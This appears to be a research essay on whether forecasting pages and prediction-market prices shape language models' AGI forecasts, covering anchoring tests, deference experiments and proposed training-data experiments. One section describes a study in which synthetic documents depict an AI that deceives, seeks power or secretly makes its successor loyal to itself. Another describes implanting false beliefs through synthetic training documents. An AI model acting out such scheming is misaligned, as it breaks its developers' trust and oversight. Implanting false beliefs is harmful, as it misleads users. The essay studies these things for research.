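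- **Use at least three wordings.** One should share no distinctive phrases with any forecasting page.
- **State today's date in half the prompts.** Some models' standard instructions already include the date, so check for this first. Ask separately what year it is.
- **Name a forecasting site in half the prompts.** Mention Metaculus, for instance, but don't give its number.
- **Repeat every prompt at least five times in fresh conversations.** In Kauk's study, the reliability of one run was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means that repeated runs give identical results. The average of five runs reached 0.85.
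- **Test the base version too, if it is available.** This is the model after pretraining only. It may not follow instructions, so give it a sentence to complete.

With three deadlines and three wordings, the test takes 180 conversations per model. Kauk's 3,330 conversations cost about $35 in total, so the test should cost a few dollars for most models.

The tester can then work out the median date, by which the model gives AGI a 50% chance. Suppose the average answers are 10% by 2028, 35% by 2032 and 60% by 2038. The median lies between the last two deadlines, and linear interpolation gives:

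2032 + 6 × (50 − 35) / (60 − 35) = 2035.6

This is August 2035 if the deadlines were on 1 January and August 2036 if they were on 31 December, so the prompt should state the full date. The straight line assumes that the probability rises by the same amount every year. If we assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, the answer is 2035.2. If a model's probability for the last deadline is below 50%, the tester should report the median as "after 2038" and not extrapolate.

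Asking a model directly for a date is simpler, but the answers are harder to compare because models can give different kinds of midpoint. Opper's 50-model poll asked for confidence intervals "with midpoints". Llama 3.3 gave the exact centre of its interval, 2052.5, while OpenAI's o3 gave a median of 2036, though the centre of its interval was 2041.

Comparing base and post-trained versions of a model can help locate the source of a forecast. But a forecast that appears only after post-training could come from the example answers used there, or post-training may have made it easier to elicit something the model had already learned. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2 on examples with all the years removed, its answers about the current year went from widely scattered to a consistent 2021, which the examples can't have taught it.

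### Which patterns would point to forecasting pages

Some results from this protocol would be hard to explain without forecasting pages, or text that quotes them:

- The model answers "April 2030", or another month that an archived copy of the page shows, when most of its other forecasts are round years.
- It brings up a requirement peculiar to one question, such as assembling a model Ferrari, that the prompt didn't mention.
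- Its forecast differs between Metaculus' exact wording and a paraphrase with the same requirements, and the exact wording brings it closer to a date Metaculus once showed.
- Naming Metaculus has the same effect, even though the prompt contains no number.

The patterns observed so far are more ambiguous. Newer models tend to give earlier AGI dates, as we'd expect if they had learned from newer Metaculus pages. But news stories, company leaders' predictions and AI progress all changed over the same years.

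A model's mention of Metaculus is also weak evidence. In the 50-model poll, Grok 4.1 Fast cited a Metaculus date of about 2027 for weak AGI, but its own forecast was 2026. OpenAI's o3 listed Metaculus alongside surveys, trends in computing power and its own adjustments. Gemini 3.1 Pro supported its 2029 date by noting that it matched the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction, which is widely repeated in general commentary on AI.

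Shared answers are harder to interpret. Models from five developers (GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and a version of Claude Opus) all gave 2032 for AGI and 2040 for superintelligence. GLM and Grok also gave the same 90% interval for AGI, 2027 to 2045. Metaculus' date was also in 2032 in March 2026, but these models' training data probably ended before then. The models may have learned from the same commentary, or from text that other models wrote. Some of the agreement could also come from a general tendency to give certain dates, since Wu and colleagues found that models' forecasts of scientific advances cluster on a few dates.

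The evidence leans against forecasting pages as the source of the models' estimates of extinction risk. The models' median of 10% lies between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, and is ten times the Metaculus forecast of 1% for extinction within five years of AGI. But the Metaculus question is narrower, so a tester could put that exact question to the models. An answer close to 1% might come from the page, or it might just reflect the narrower question. Asking a paraphrase with the same deadline would help distinguish these explanations.

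## Measuring anchoring and deference to a crowd forecast

A tester can measure how strongly a crowd forecast can influence a model by putting one in the prompt. The tester then controls both the number and its stated source, which isn't possible with a page the model has already trained on. Prompt experiments can separate anchoring from deference, but they give only indirect evidence about training data.

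### Weight on advice

Suppose a model makes a forecast, learns the crowd's forecast, and then makes another. The weight on advice is the share of the gap that it closes:

*w* = (second forecast − first forecast) / (crowd forecast − first forecast)

If a model forecasts 20%, is shown a crowd forecast of 60% and moves to 50%, it has closed 30 points of the 40-point gap, so the weight *w* is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the model kept its original forecast, and a weight of 1 means it adopted the crowd's.

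Percentage points are misleading near 0% and 100%. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance of extinction, is shown a crowd forecast of 1%, and moves to 2%. It has moved eight of the nine points toward the crowd, for a weight of 0.89, but its estimate is still twice the crowd's. Log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), work better here because they reflect ratios between small probabilities. On that scale the three forecasts are −2.20, −4.60 and −3.89, and the weight is 0.71. The choice of scale makes little difference in the middle of the range, where the weight in the first example becomes 0.77 in log-odds.

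Random variation in a model's forecasts can look like influence from the crowd. Suppose a model's forecasts for a question average 30%, but its first is 20%. Even if the model ignores the crowd's 60%, its next forecast will be 30% on average, and the formula will give the crowd an average weight of 0.25. Averaging several first forecasts reduces this problem.

Another solution is to show the model different crowd forecasts in separate conversations, without first asking for its own. If its forecasts average 42% when the crowd forecast is 30%, and 58% when it is 70%, the weight it gives the crowd is (58 − 42)/(70 − 30), or 0.4. Separate conversations also keep earlier answers out of the model's context, so it can't stick to them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, discussed below, hid the model's first answer in some conditions for this reason.

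### Experiments with real crowd forecasts

An early experiment used 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast each question three times. After each forecast, they gave the model the human median and let it revise. The revisions improved accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts did better still. Averaging gives the human median a fixed weight of 0.5, so the weights the models chose did worse than a rule that ignored the details of each question.

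According to the preprint *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), the prompt told the models that a single forecaster rarely beats the crowd and asked them to explain how they had balanced the risks of trusting the crowd too little or too much. This encouraged deference, so we can't tell how much weight the models would have given the crowd's forecast without that advice.

A more recent study compared several ways of presenting a price. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, used 856 Kalshi markets on whether a company would say a particular word during its next earnings call. They gave GPT-5.1 each market's price from a week before the call, along with company news and a transcript of the previous call. (One of the authors works at Kalshi.)

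| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with no context | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.1 with news and transcript | 0.199 |
| The same, with the price added as plain text | 0.167 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and update it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% GPT-5.1's updated forecast | 0.139 |

GPT-5.1 forecast better when it saw the market price, and the improvement was larger when the prompt told it to treat the price as a starting point. But it would have done better by simply repeating the price. The blend beat the price by only 0.001, which may be chance.

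The market price's total weight in that blend is above 0.7, because GPT-5.1's forecast already took the price into account. If GPT-5.1 gave the price a weight of 0.5, for example, the total would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

On 70 of the markets, GPT-5.1's updated forecast and the price were on opposite sides of 50%. GPT-5.1 was closer to the outcome than the price was in 22 of the 38 cases where the price was between 50% and 70%, but in only 1 of the 14 where the price was above 70%. The samples are small, but they suggest that a model should be more cautious about contradicting a price far from 50% than one near it.

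*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, from April 2026, calls the crowd forecast the "most powerful single input" on market questions. It scores forecasts on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. On 200 market questions, repeating the crowd forecast scored 81.5. The paper's system, which also searched the web, scored 83.8, but the difference could be due to chance.

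The paper also tested three models in simpler versions of the system that had the crowd forecast and the same search tools but kept no running summary of the evidence. All three scored between 78.9 and 80.4, which is worse than if they had just repeated the crowd forecast. Adding the summary raised two of them above 81.5, but not GPT-5.4. Being able to look up the last 60 days of prices on Polymarket and Manifold questions, which might have helped the system judge how far to trust a market, didn't seem to help.

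Models don't always adopt a market price, even when they rely on it heavily. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, forecasts based on Kalshi data alone were only slightly less accurate on average than forecasts based on Kalshi data and news. Models given both mostly stayed close to the price but avoided extreme probabilities. Llama 4 Scout rarely matched prices that implied near certainty. However, the comparison covered only markets that resolved yes, where a higher forecast always looks better in hindsight, so we would also need markets that resolved no to tell whether this caution was a mistake.

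All of these experiments used real crowd forecasts and named their real source. A model that moved towards any number in its prompt would also have become more accurate, so the results can't distinguish deference from anchoring.

### False and irrelevant numbers

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, came closer to separating the two by changing the source and keeping the number the same. The test used 50 factual questions with numerical answers. Each prompt included a number that was 1.5 times too high or too low, and attributed it either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". Jhang then calculated an anchoring index:

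*A* = (ln *high answer* − ln *low answer*) / (ln *high number* − ln *low number*)

This index is the weight from the two-number method above, on a logarithmic scale. Jhang defines source selectivity as the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random number. Selectivity is near zero for a model that is only anchored and high for one that defers.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved towards the random numbers. The anchoring index was also low for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.04, but it was 0.95 for the small model Qwen3-8B, which nearly adopted the random numbers as its estimates. When the prompt asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b, so a prompt that reduces anchoring in one model may increase it in another.

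These results may understate how anchored the best models would be on a question about when AGI will arrive, since nobody knows the answer. There is no reason for an anchor to move a model's estimate when the model can already answer correctly, and in Jhang's preliminary screening, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions for a formal test.

Another of Jhang's experiments avoided this problem by asking which of two options was better for a person in an everyday situation. Telling the models that one option was the current or default choice, and that someone had picked it at random, often had little effect. But when an independent adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances switched from one option to the other, every model's probability changed by more than five points.

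Other studies also find that anchoring varies widely between models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) puts the human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6 and finds that most of the models it tested were at that level or above. Larger models and reasoning models were less prone to anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds the same for reasoning models in simulated price negotiations. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) finds mostly positive but very uneven effects in six open models. But Jhang cites a 2026 study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to ignore the number, so a capable model isn't necessarily immune.

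*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) linked anchoring to connections between a model's components, which explained it better than the individual components did. A similar analysis might show whether a price from a trusted site and a random number affect a model's answer through the same connections, but nobody seems to have tried this.

The clearest evidence of deference comes from yes-or-no questions. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that one, three, five or nine others had all given the same answer. They described the others as friends, experts or other language models, and made the answer correct about half the time. On questions about a reading passage, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it was attributed to nine experts and 16.0% of the time when it was attributed to nine language models. Friends had about as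 much influence as language models.

Without any advice, the models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong. Advice from language models therefore added about 5 percentage points of error, while advice from experts added about 25. For Llama 3.3, Bajaj and Tiganj found that nine wrong experts shifted the log-odds towards their answer by an average of 7.97, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. Nine wrong friends shifted the log-odds by 2.31, which multiplies the odds by about 10.

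The models could have checked the experts' answer against the passage, so they seem to have deferred too much. But they didn't know the experts were right only half the time, and nine real experts who agreed would usually deserve a lot of weight. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that post-training may be partly responsible, because it rewards models for going along with the context they are given.

### When deference is good sense

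Moving towards a random number is always a fault. Moving towards a crowd forecast can be right, and the best amount depends on how accurate the model and the crowd have been on similar questions. Let *M* be the model's Brier score without the crowd forecast, *K* the crowd's Brier score on the same questions, and *C* the average product of their errors, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. The fixed weight on the crowd that gives the lowest Brier score is:

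*w*\* = (*M* − *C*) / (*M* + *K* − 2*C*)

In the study by Kim and colleagues, *M* was 0.199 and *K* was 0.140. They didn't publish *C*, but if it was 0.12, the best weight on the market's forecast would be 0.079/0.099, or about 0.8. If *C* was 0.14 or more, the best weight would be 1, because the model's errors would overlap too much with the market's for the model's forecast to add anything.

Other results support heavy deference on ordinary questions. *AIA Forecaster*'s most accurate mix gave about two-thirds of the weight to the market, and the models Douven tested had Brier scores about twice as high as the market's. A model that shifts most of the way to a busy election market is therefore probably behaving sensibly.

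Still, a model can give good advice too much weight. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared changes in a model's confidence with those of an ideal reasoner who accounts for the adviser's accuracy. Suppose you are 70% sure of A, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time says B. Your odds on A should fall from 7:3 to 7:12, which is 37%. In the study, the model changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal reasoner after opposing advice, and by about the right amount after supporting advice. A model like this would change its confidence too much whenever a crowd disagreed with it.

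No AGI question has resolved, so *M*, *K* and *C* are unknown and we can't calculate the best weight for distant AI questions. Using a weight from elections would assume that the crowd is as skilled at forecasting AI, and there is little evidence for that. We also can't rely on the number of traders to set the weight, since even a busy market on human extinction would have the payout problem.

It is still reasonable for a model to move some way towards the crowd's date, because a current crowd forecast takes in recent news, while the model's own AGI date may rest on information that is years old. The model's date has no track record either. But adopting a single group's date is hard to defend. A model that sees Metaculus' April 2030 should also consider the expert panel's 2050, and point out that the two groups were answering different questions.

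### One number, four sources

A fuller test would attribute the same number to four sources:

- a market with 5,000 traders and $2 million in trading
- a market with three traders
- an anonymous comment on a web page
- a random draw

The prompts should otherwise be identical and shouldn't tell the model whether to use the number. For each source, the number is 30% in half the conversations and 70% in the other half. The questions should be ones that no forecasting site has listed and that were still open at the model's knowledge cutoff, so that the model can't recall a price or outcome. With 50 questions and five conversations for each combination of question, source and number, the test takes 2,000 conversations. Another 250 without any number would show what the model predicts on its own.

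These are invented results for three models:

| Source of the number | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy market | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Market with three traders | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Anonymous comment | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Random draw | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Model A defers to sources roughly in proportion to how reliable they are. Model B is anchored, since its forecast moves nearly as far for a random draw as for a busy market. Model C isn't anchored, but it defers to anything called a market. That would be a serious weakness on AI questions, where some markets have only a couple of dozen traders. A test that compared only a busy market with a random draw would have given models A and C the same result.

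The tester should look at individual answers as well as averages. A weight of 0.6 could mean that a model always moves 60% of the way to the crowd forecast, or that it copies the forecast in 60% of conversations and ignores it in the rest. Counting the answers that exactly match the forecast would distinguish the two cases.

Half the questions could be about events in the next few months and half about AI in the 2030s or later. If a model adjusts for track records, it should give the busy market less weight on the distant questions. If it gives the market the same weight on both, it is probably responding to the market's size and not to how accurate such markets are on each kind of question.

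### From the prompt to the training data

A model might give a crowd forecast a lot of weight when it appears in the prompt but very little when the same forecast was in its training data. A number in a prompt is exact and comes with a source, and the user has implied that it matters by including it. A number from training may be years old, mixed up with other numbers, or detached from its source, and the model has to apply it to the question without a reminder. But a model can disregard a number in the prompt if it recognizes that the number is unreliable. This is harder with a number from training, which may have shaped the forecast without the model being able to identify it.

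The two kinds of influence can also combine. Suppose a remembered price has a weight of *u* in the model's first forecast, and the price hasn't changed since. If the model then sees the price and closes a share *w* of the gap between its forecast and the price, the price's total weight is 1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *w*). With a *u* of 0.2 and a *w* of 0.75, the total is 0.8. The prompt experiment measures only *w*. If the model had fully absorbed the price in training, there would be no gap left to close, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the crowd had no influence.

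A bridging test could help connect the two. With search turned off, the tester runs four kinds of conversation, several times each:

1. The model forecasts AGI, and the prompt doesn't mention any forecasting site.
2. The model first states Metaculus' date for AGI from memory, then makes its own forecast.
3. The model first states Metaculus' date for something unrelated, such as a crewed landing on Mars, then forecasts AGI.
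4. The prompt supplies the date that the model recalled in the second kind of conversation and attributes it to Metaculus. The model then forecasts AGI.

Suppose the model forecasts 2040 in the first kind of conversation. In the second, it recalls 2031 and forecasts 2036. Its forecast has moved four of the nine years towards the recalled date, so that date has a weight of 4/9, or 0.44. If its forecast stays at 2040 after it recalls the Mars date, it isn't just moving towards whatever year it last mentioned. If it forecasts 2035 in the fourth kind, the weight is 5/9, or 0.56, and the date has about as much influence from memory as from the prompt.

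If the forecasts in the first two kinds of conversation are both close to the recalled date, the model may have been using the date all along, or it may have made one up to match its own forecast. Archived copies of the page would help distinguish these cases too. The prompt should also allow the model to answer that it doesn't know, because some models overestimate what they remember. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*'s recall test, Llama 4 Scout claimed to recognize events even in categories where nearly all its answers were wrong, while GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to recall.

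Even a clear result would show only how a stored forecast can affect a model's answers once the model has recalled it. Most users who ask about AGI don't mention Metaculus first, so their questions may not prompt that recall.

### Training forecasters on prices or outcomes

Some developers train models to forecast, often on questions from prediction markets. They can reward a model for matching the market price or the outcome, and this choice could affect how much the model defers to crowds.

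Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small Qwen models on the 512 most-traded Polymarket markets. Each model received the question, its rules and a summary of the news, and earned more reward the closer its forecast was to the market price. The smallest model's score improved from −1.66 to −0.42, where values closer to zero mean a better match. The much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62.

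Levy chose prices because outcomes are noisy. If an event has a 30% chance and happens anyway, a model that correctly answered 30% gets less reward than one that answered 90%. To measure the effect of this noise, he used school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. Models that he rewarded for being close to the right answer got about 75% of the problems right. He then treated each right answer as a probability, used it to draw a random yes or no, and rewarded models for being close to 100 for yes or 0 for no. Those models got about 65% right, no better than models he rewarded only for using the correct format.

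Levy trained models on the real outcomes of Manifold and Metaculus questions, and the models ended up answering 50% to everything. He later wrote that his training method had a flaw that weakens this result. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that outcome-based training improved Brier scores by 5% to 10% in two other studies. They also warn that models trained for too long make extreme forecasts near 0% or 100%.

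The effect on deference probably depends on whether the model can see the price during training. If it can, and the reward is for matching the price, copying the price earns the full reward even when the market has only three traders. This should push the weight on advice towards 1. If the reward instead depends on the outcome, the model does best by relying on prices only as far as they have been accurate. It could also learn to discount thin markets, as long as the training questions include some and the prompt gives the number of traders.

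Levy's models almost never received the price. Of 1,024 news summaries he prepared, one contained the exact price, seven contained a number close to it, and ten contained out-of-date prices. His models therefore learned to produce forecasts like the crowd's from the news, which is different from deferring to a crowd forecast in a prompt. This kind of training could even weaken deference, because the model learns to forecast without a price.

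Lee and colleagues favour training on both prices and outcomes, because a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market. They describe an earlier system that counted a forecast as correct if it matched the market price or was up to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market was at 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted. They also suggest giving thin markets less weight in training and telling the model how reliable each price is.

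None of these methods can teach a model how much to trust a crowd about AGI, because training on outcomes requires questions that have resolved. A model might learn from thousands of sports and election markets to give a busy market a weight of 0.8, then apply the same weight to a forecast for 2040. No one seems to have published measurements of weight on advice before and after forecasting training. A developer could get them by running the four-source test on both versions of a model and scoring the distant AI questions separately.

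## Testing cause and effect by changing the training data

Researchers could directly test how forecasting pages affect language models by training otherwise identical models on different versions of the data and comparing their answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but there is a large experiment on a related kind of text.

### Text about AI and the choices models make

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave worse. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each version trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. The versions differed in what they read about AI:

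- **Unfiltered:** the ordinary data.
- **Filtered:** a list of words and phrases picked out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the web text, and other web text took its place.
- **Misaligned AI added:** the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents (written by other language models) in which an AI deceives people, seeks power or otherwise acts against its developers' wishes.
- **Aligned AI added:** the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI faces the same temptations and behaves well.

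The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to their developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook. These had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

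The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. All four versions had the same post-training, and the post-trained models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Before, matched questions | Before, held-out questions | After, matched questions | After, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
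| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to the held-out questions. Text about misaligned AI added six points on the matched questions and none on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on descriptions of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

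Text about misaligned AI had a larger immediate effect when it came late in training. When Tice and colleagues put 500 million tokens of it into the last 1% of training, the rate of misaligned choices rose to 74%. Spreading 5.5 billion tokens throughout training had raised the rate only to 51%. After post-training, the rate was still 43% for the model given the late text, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

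This is good evidence that training text about AI can change a model's answers, but we can't learn much from it about forecasting pages. Tice and colleagues measured choices in short scenarios and never asked a model when AGI would arrive. Their filter would have removed many forecasting pages, since it excluded any document with a name such as "OpenAI", or with "AI" and a term such as "existential risk". But it also removed news, research and science fiction, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 45% to 31% came from removing any one kind of page. They also trained each version only once, so a gap as small as six points could be chance.

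### How a statement in training reaches an answer

A forecasting page can affect a model's advice only if the model uses something it read in training that isn't in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early example, in which a model trained on text about Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German, replied in German when prompted as Pangolin. The example comes from the research behind *Taken out of context* (2023), which found that larger models were better at this kind of reasoning, even when they had to combine facts from two documents.

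Unlike the chatbot facts, a crowd's AGI date conflicts with plenty of other training data. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested what happens when a statement conflicts with a pattern in the training examples. They trained a Llama 2 model on conversations in which the assistant always refused to give medical advice, and on statements that it should give advice about certain body parts. The statements raised the log-odds of giving advice by an average of 0.58. This multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 1% chance becomes about 1.8%, although the paper gives 3%.

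In a similar task with models of 330 million to 175 billion parameters, the influence of such statements grew surprisingly little with model size. If statements about AGI dates work the same way, a few pages with a 2030 forecast would have only a small effect on a model whose other training text mostly implies a later date.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model might also learn more from a forecasting site than from an anonymous blog. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this idea with made-up sources.

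The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings. One training document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, and another might ask what xyz did and give the answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers in other documents, and definitions with the other tag never did.

They then trained the model on definitions of new strings, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. The model later answered questions about the new strings better if their definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned to take in more from the source that had been right before, without being told which source that was. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repeats. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

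A site's name could work like one of these tags. If a corpus contains many Metaculus forecasts about elections and product launches, along with news stories that confirm them, a model might learn to absorb new Metaculus forecasts more readily. These could include the forecast date for AGI, even though the forecasters have no track record on that question.

The effect may be weaker in practice. The tags in the main experiment were always right or always wrong, and the effect shrank when Krasheninnikov and colleagues made them less consistent. A single 70% forecast is neither right nor wrong, so a model would need to see many resolved questions to learn that a site is well calibrated. In an odd exception to the main result, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag when it was asked directly who a string stood for.

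On these direct questions, the reliable tag made a difference only when the person's name came last in the definition. By analogy, a model might learn more from a page that gives the question before the forecast than from one that gives the forecast first.

### How firmly implanted beliefs hold

Researchers can make a model believe a chosen claim by training it on thousands of synthetic documents that treat the claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 40,000 documents per claim and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

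One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained models generally applied their false beliefs in related tasks, which for this claim included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tended to keep those beliefs when told that their training had included something false, or when another model argued against them for four turns, and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

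Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but marked it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The firmest beliefs were about plausible events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity, and the classifiers couldn't pick out any of the false claims about later events.

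An AGI date is probably closer to the Indonesian claim than to the one about gravity, because nothing in the training data can show that a date such as 2030 is wrong. This suggests that enough documents could firmly implant a belief in such a date. But Slocum and colleagues used software to generate documents that all agreed with each other and were designed to be detailed and convincing. A web corpus may contain Metaculus dates for general AI that are decades apart.

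Training also produced firmer beliefs than prompting did. Slocum and colleagues wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the best one. The prompted models applied the claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to close this gap by training a model to treat facts in its prompt as true, using 200 to 500 documents per fact. The model did better than one with an ordinary prompt, but it still abandoned the facts when users pushed back over several turns. A model might therefore be easier to talk out of a crowd forecast it read in a prompt than one it learned in training.

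### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of forecasting pages, a developer could train four versions of the same model, with everything else in the corpus unchanged:

| Version | Forecasting pages about AGI |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Stay as the crawler saved them |
| Removed | Make way for other web text of the same length |
| Masked | Stay, but with a blank in place of every forecast |
| Shifted | Stay, but with every AGI date moved ten years later |

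In the shifted pages, a median of April 2030 becomes April 2040, and a 35% chance of AGI by 2030 becomes a 35% chance by 2040. Comments that mention the forecast also have to change to keep the page consistent. The dates of past events and of comments stay the same. News stories that quote the crowd's forecast also stay the same, because a developer who drops forecasting pages would still have those stories in the corpus. A follow-up experiment could change those stories too.

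The main outcome is each version's median date for AGI, measured with the protocol described earlier. The tester should also ask each version what date Metaculus gives for AGI, when people will land on Mars, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Tests of general ability would show whether the edits also made the model worse at other tasks.

Suppose the crowd's date is 2030 and the four versions give these invented results:

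| Version | Model's median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2036 |
| Removed | 2038 |
| Masked | 2038 |
| Shifted | 2038.5 |

Moving the dates on the pages by 10 years moved the model's forecast by 2.5 years, so the crowd's date has a weight of 25%. The removed version supports this estimate. Without the pages, the model forecasts AGI in 2038, and moving 25% of the way from 2038 to the crowd's date of 2030 gives 2036, which matches the unchanged version. The masked version shows that the effect came from the numbers, not the comments or background.

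Other results would mean different things:

- **Only the shifted version differs.** The model follows the crowd's date, but that date is close to what it would have predicted anyway. An experiment that only removed the pages would have missed this.
- **The masked version matches the unchanged one, but the removed version differs.** The arguments and background on the pages matter more than the forecasts.
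- **The shifted version recalls a later Metaculus date but keeps its own forecast.** The model has learned what the crowd predicts without adopting it.
- **The forecast for Mars moves as well.** The edits have changed the model's forecasts more generally, or the difference is due to chance.
- **All four versions agree.** Any effect of the pages is too small for the experiment to detect.

The control text has to match the edited text in length. For example, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares a model trained on 13.6 million tokens of synthetic documents with one trained on the same amount of ordinary educational web pages, so that only the content differs.

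Chance differences between training runs are harder to deal with. If the AGI dates from repeated runs of the same version had a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the developer would need about six runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-year shift. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, so 24 runs would take about 480,000 hours.

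A cheaper design would use many forecasting questions and only two models. The developer randomly splits 200 questions about dates, from Mars landings to new vaccines, into two halves. One model trains on pages with the first half of the dates shifted, and the other on pages with the second half shifted. If one model happens to expect everything later, that difference cancels out because each model has shifted dates for half the questions. Questions about AI should all be in the same half, since a later date for one could affect a model's answers to the others. This design would give a good estimate of how much forecasting pages influence models in general, but a much less certain estimate for AGI.

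The developer could also save money by changing only the last billion tokens of training, which is about 1/550 of the total, or roughly 40 chip-hours for a model of this size. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added its documents late, points out that this could bias the result in either direction. Late documents may have more influence because the model learned them last, but mixing them in from the start could have an even stronger effect.

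An even easier first step would be to ask the filtered and unfiltered models that Tice and colleagues released when AGI will arrive. If they gave similar dates, that would suggest that discussion of AI in the training data had little effect on forecasts from models of this size. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the filter removed much more than forecasting pages, and the filtered model may have barely learned what AGI is.

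### How much text it would take

Forecasting pages are probably a much smaller part of a corpus than the text that Tice and colleagues added. In a hypothetical corpus of 500 billion tokens, 100 million tokens from forecasting pages would make up 0.02%, a fiftieth of the 1% in their experiment. If one in a hundred of those pages were about when AGI will arrive, the AGI pages would contain a million tokens, or 0.0002% of the corpus.

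For a single topic, however, the gap is smaller than these percentages suggest. Tice and colleagues spread 5.5 billion tokens over 2,671 scenarios, or about 2 million tokens per scenario. A million tokens about one date is half that. The comparison still favors forecasting pages, because all the synthetic documents depicted aligned AI, so documents on one scenario probably reinforced the lesson of the others.

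A developer could make the effect easier to detect by adding more forecasting pages, but would then have to estimate how large the effect is in an ordinary corpus. Suppose that fifty times the usual amount moved the date a model predicts for AGI by five years. If the effect were proportional to the amount of text, the usual amount would move the date by about five weeks.

We have little reason to assume the effect is proportional to the amount of data. Tice and colleagues got a larger change from 500 million tokens at the end of training than from 5.5 billion spread throughout. The experiment should therefore include the natural amount of prediction market pages as well as, say, ten and fifty times as much. The extra pages should be different copies or rewordings, since repeating the same page fifty times might mainly teach the model to recite it.

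### Whether the forecast would change conduct

The date when a model expects AGI could affect the advice it gives users. A model that expects AGI in 2030 might advise against ten years of medical training, while one that expects it in 2050 might recommend it. Slocum and colleagues' results make this plausible, since their models used implanted beliefs in practical tasks without being reminded of them. No one seems to have published a test of this with AGI dates, but it would be easy to ask all four versions of the model the same questions about careers, savings and business plans.

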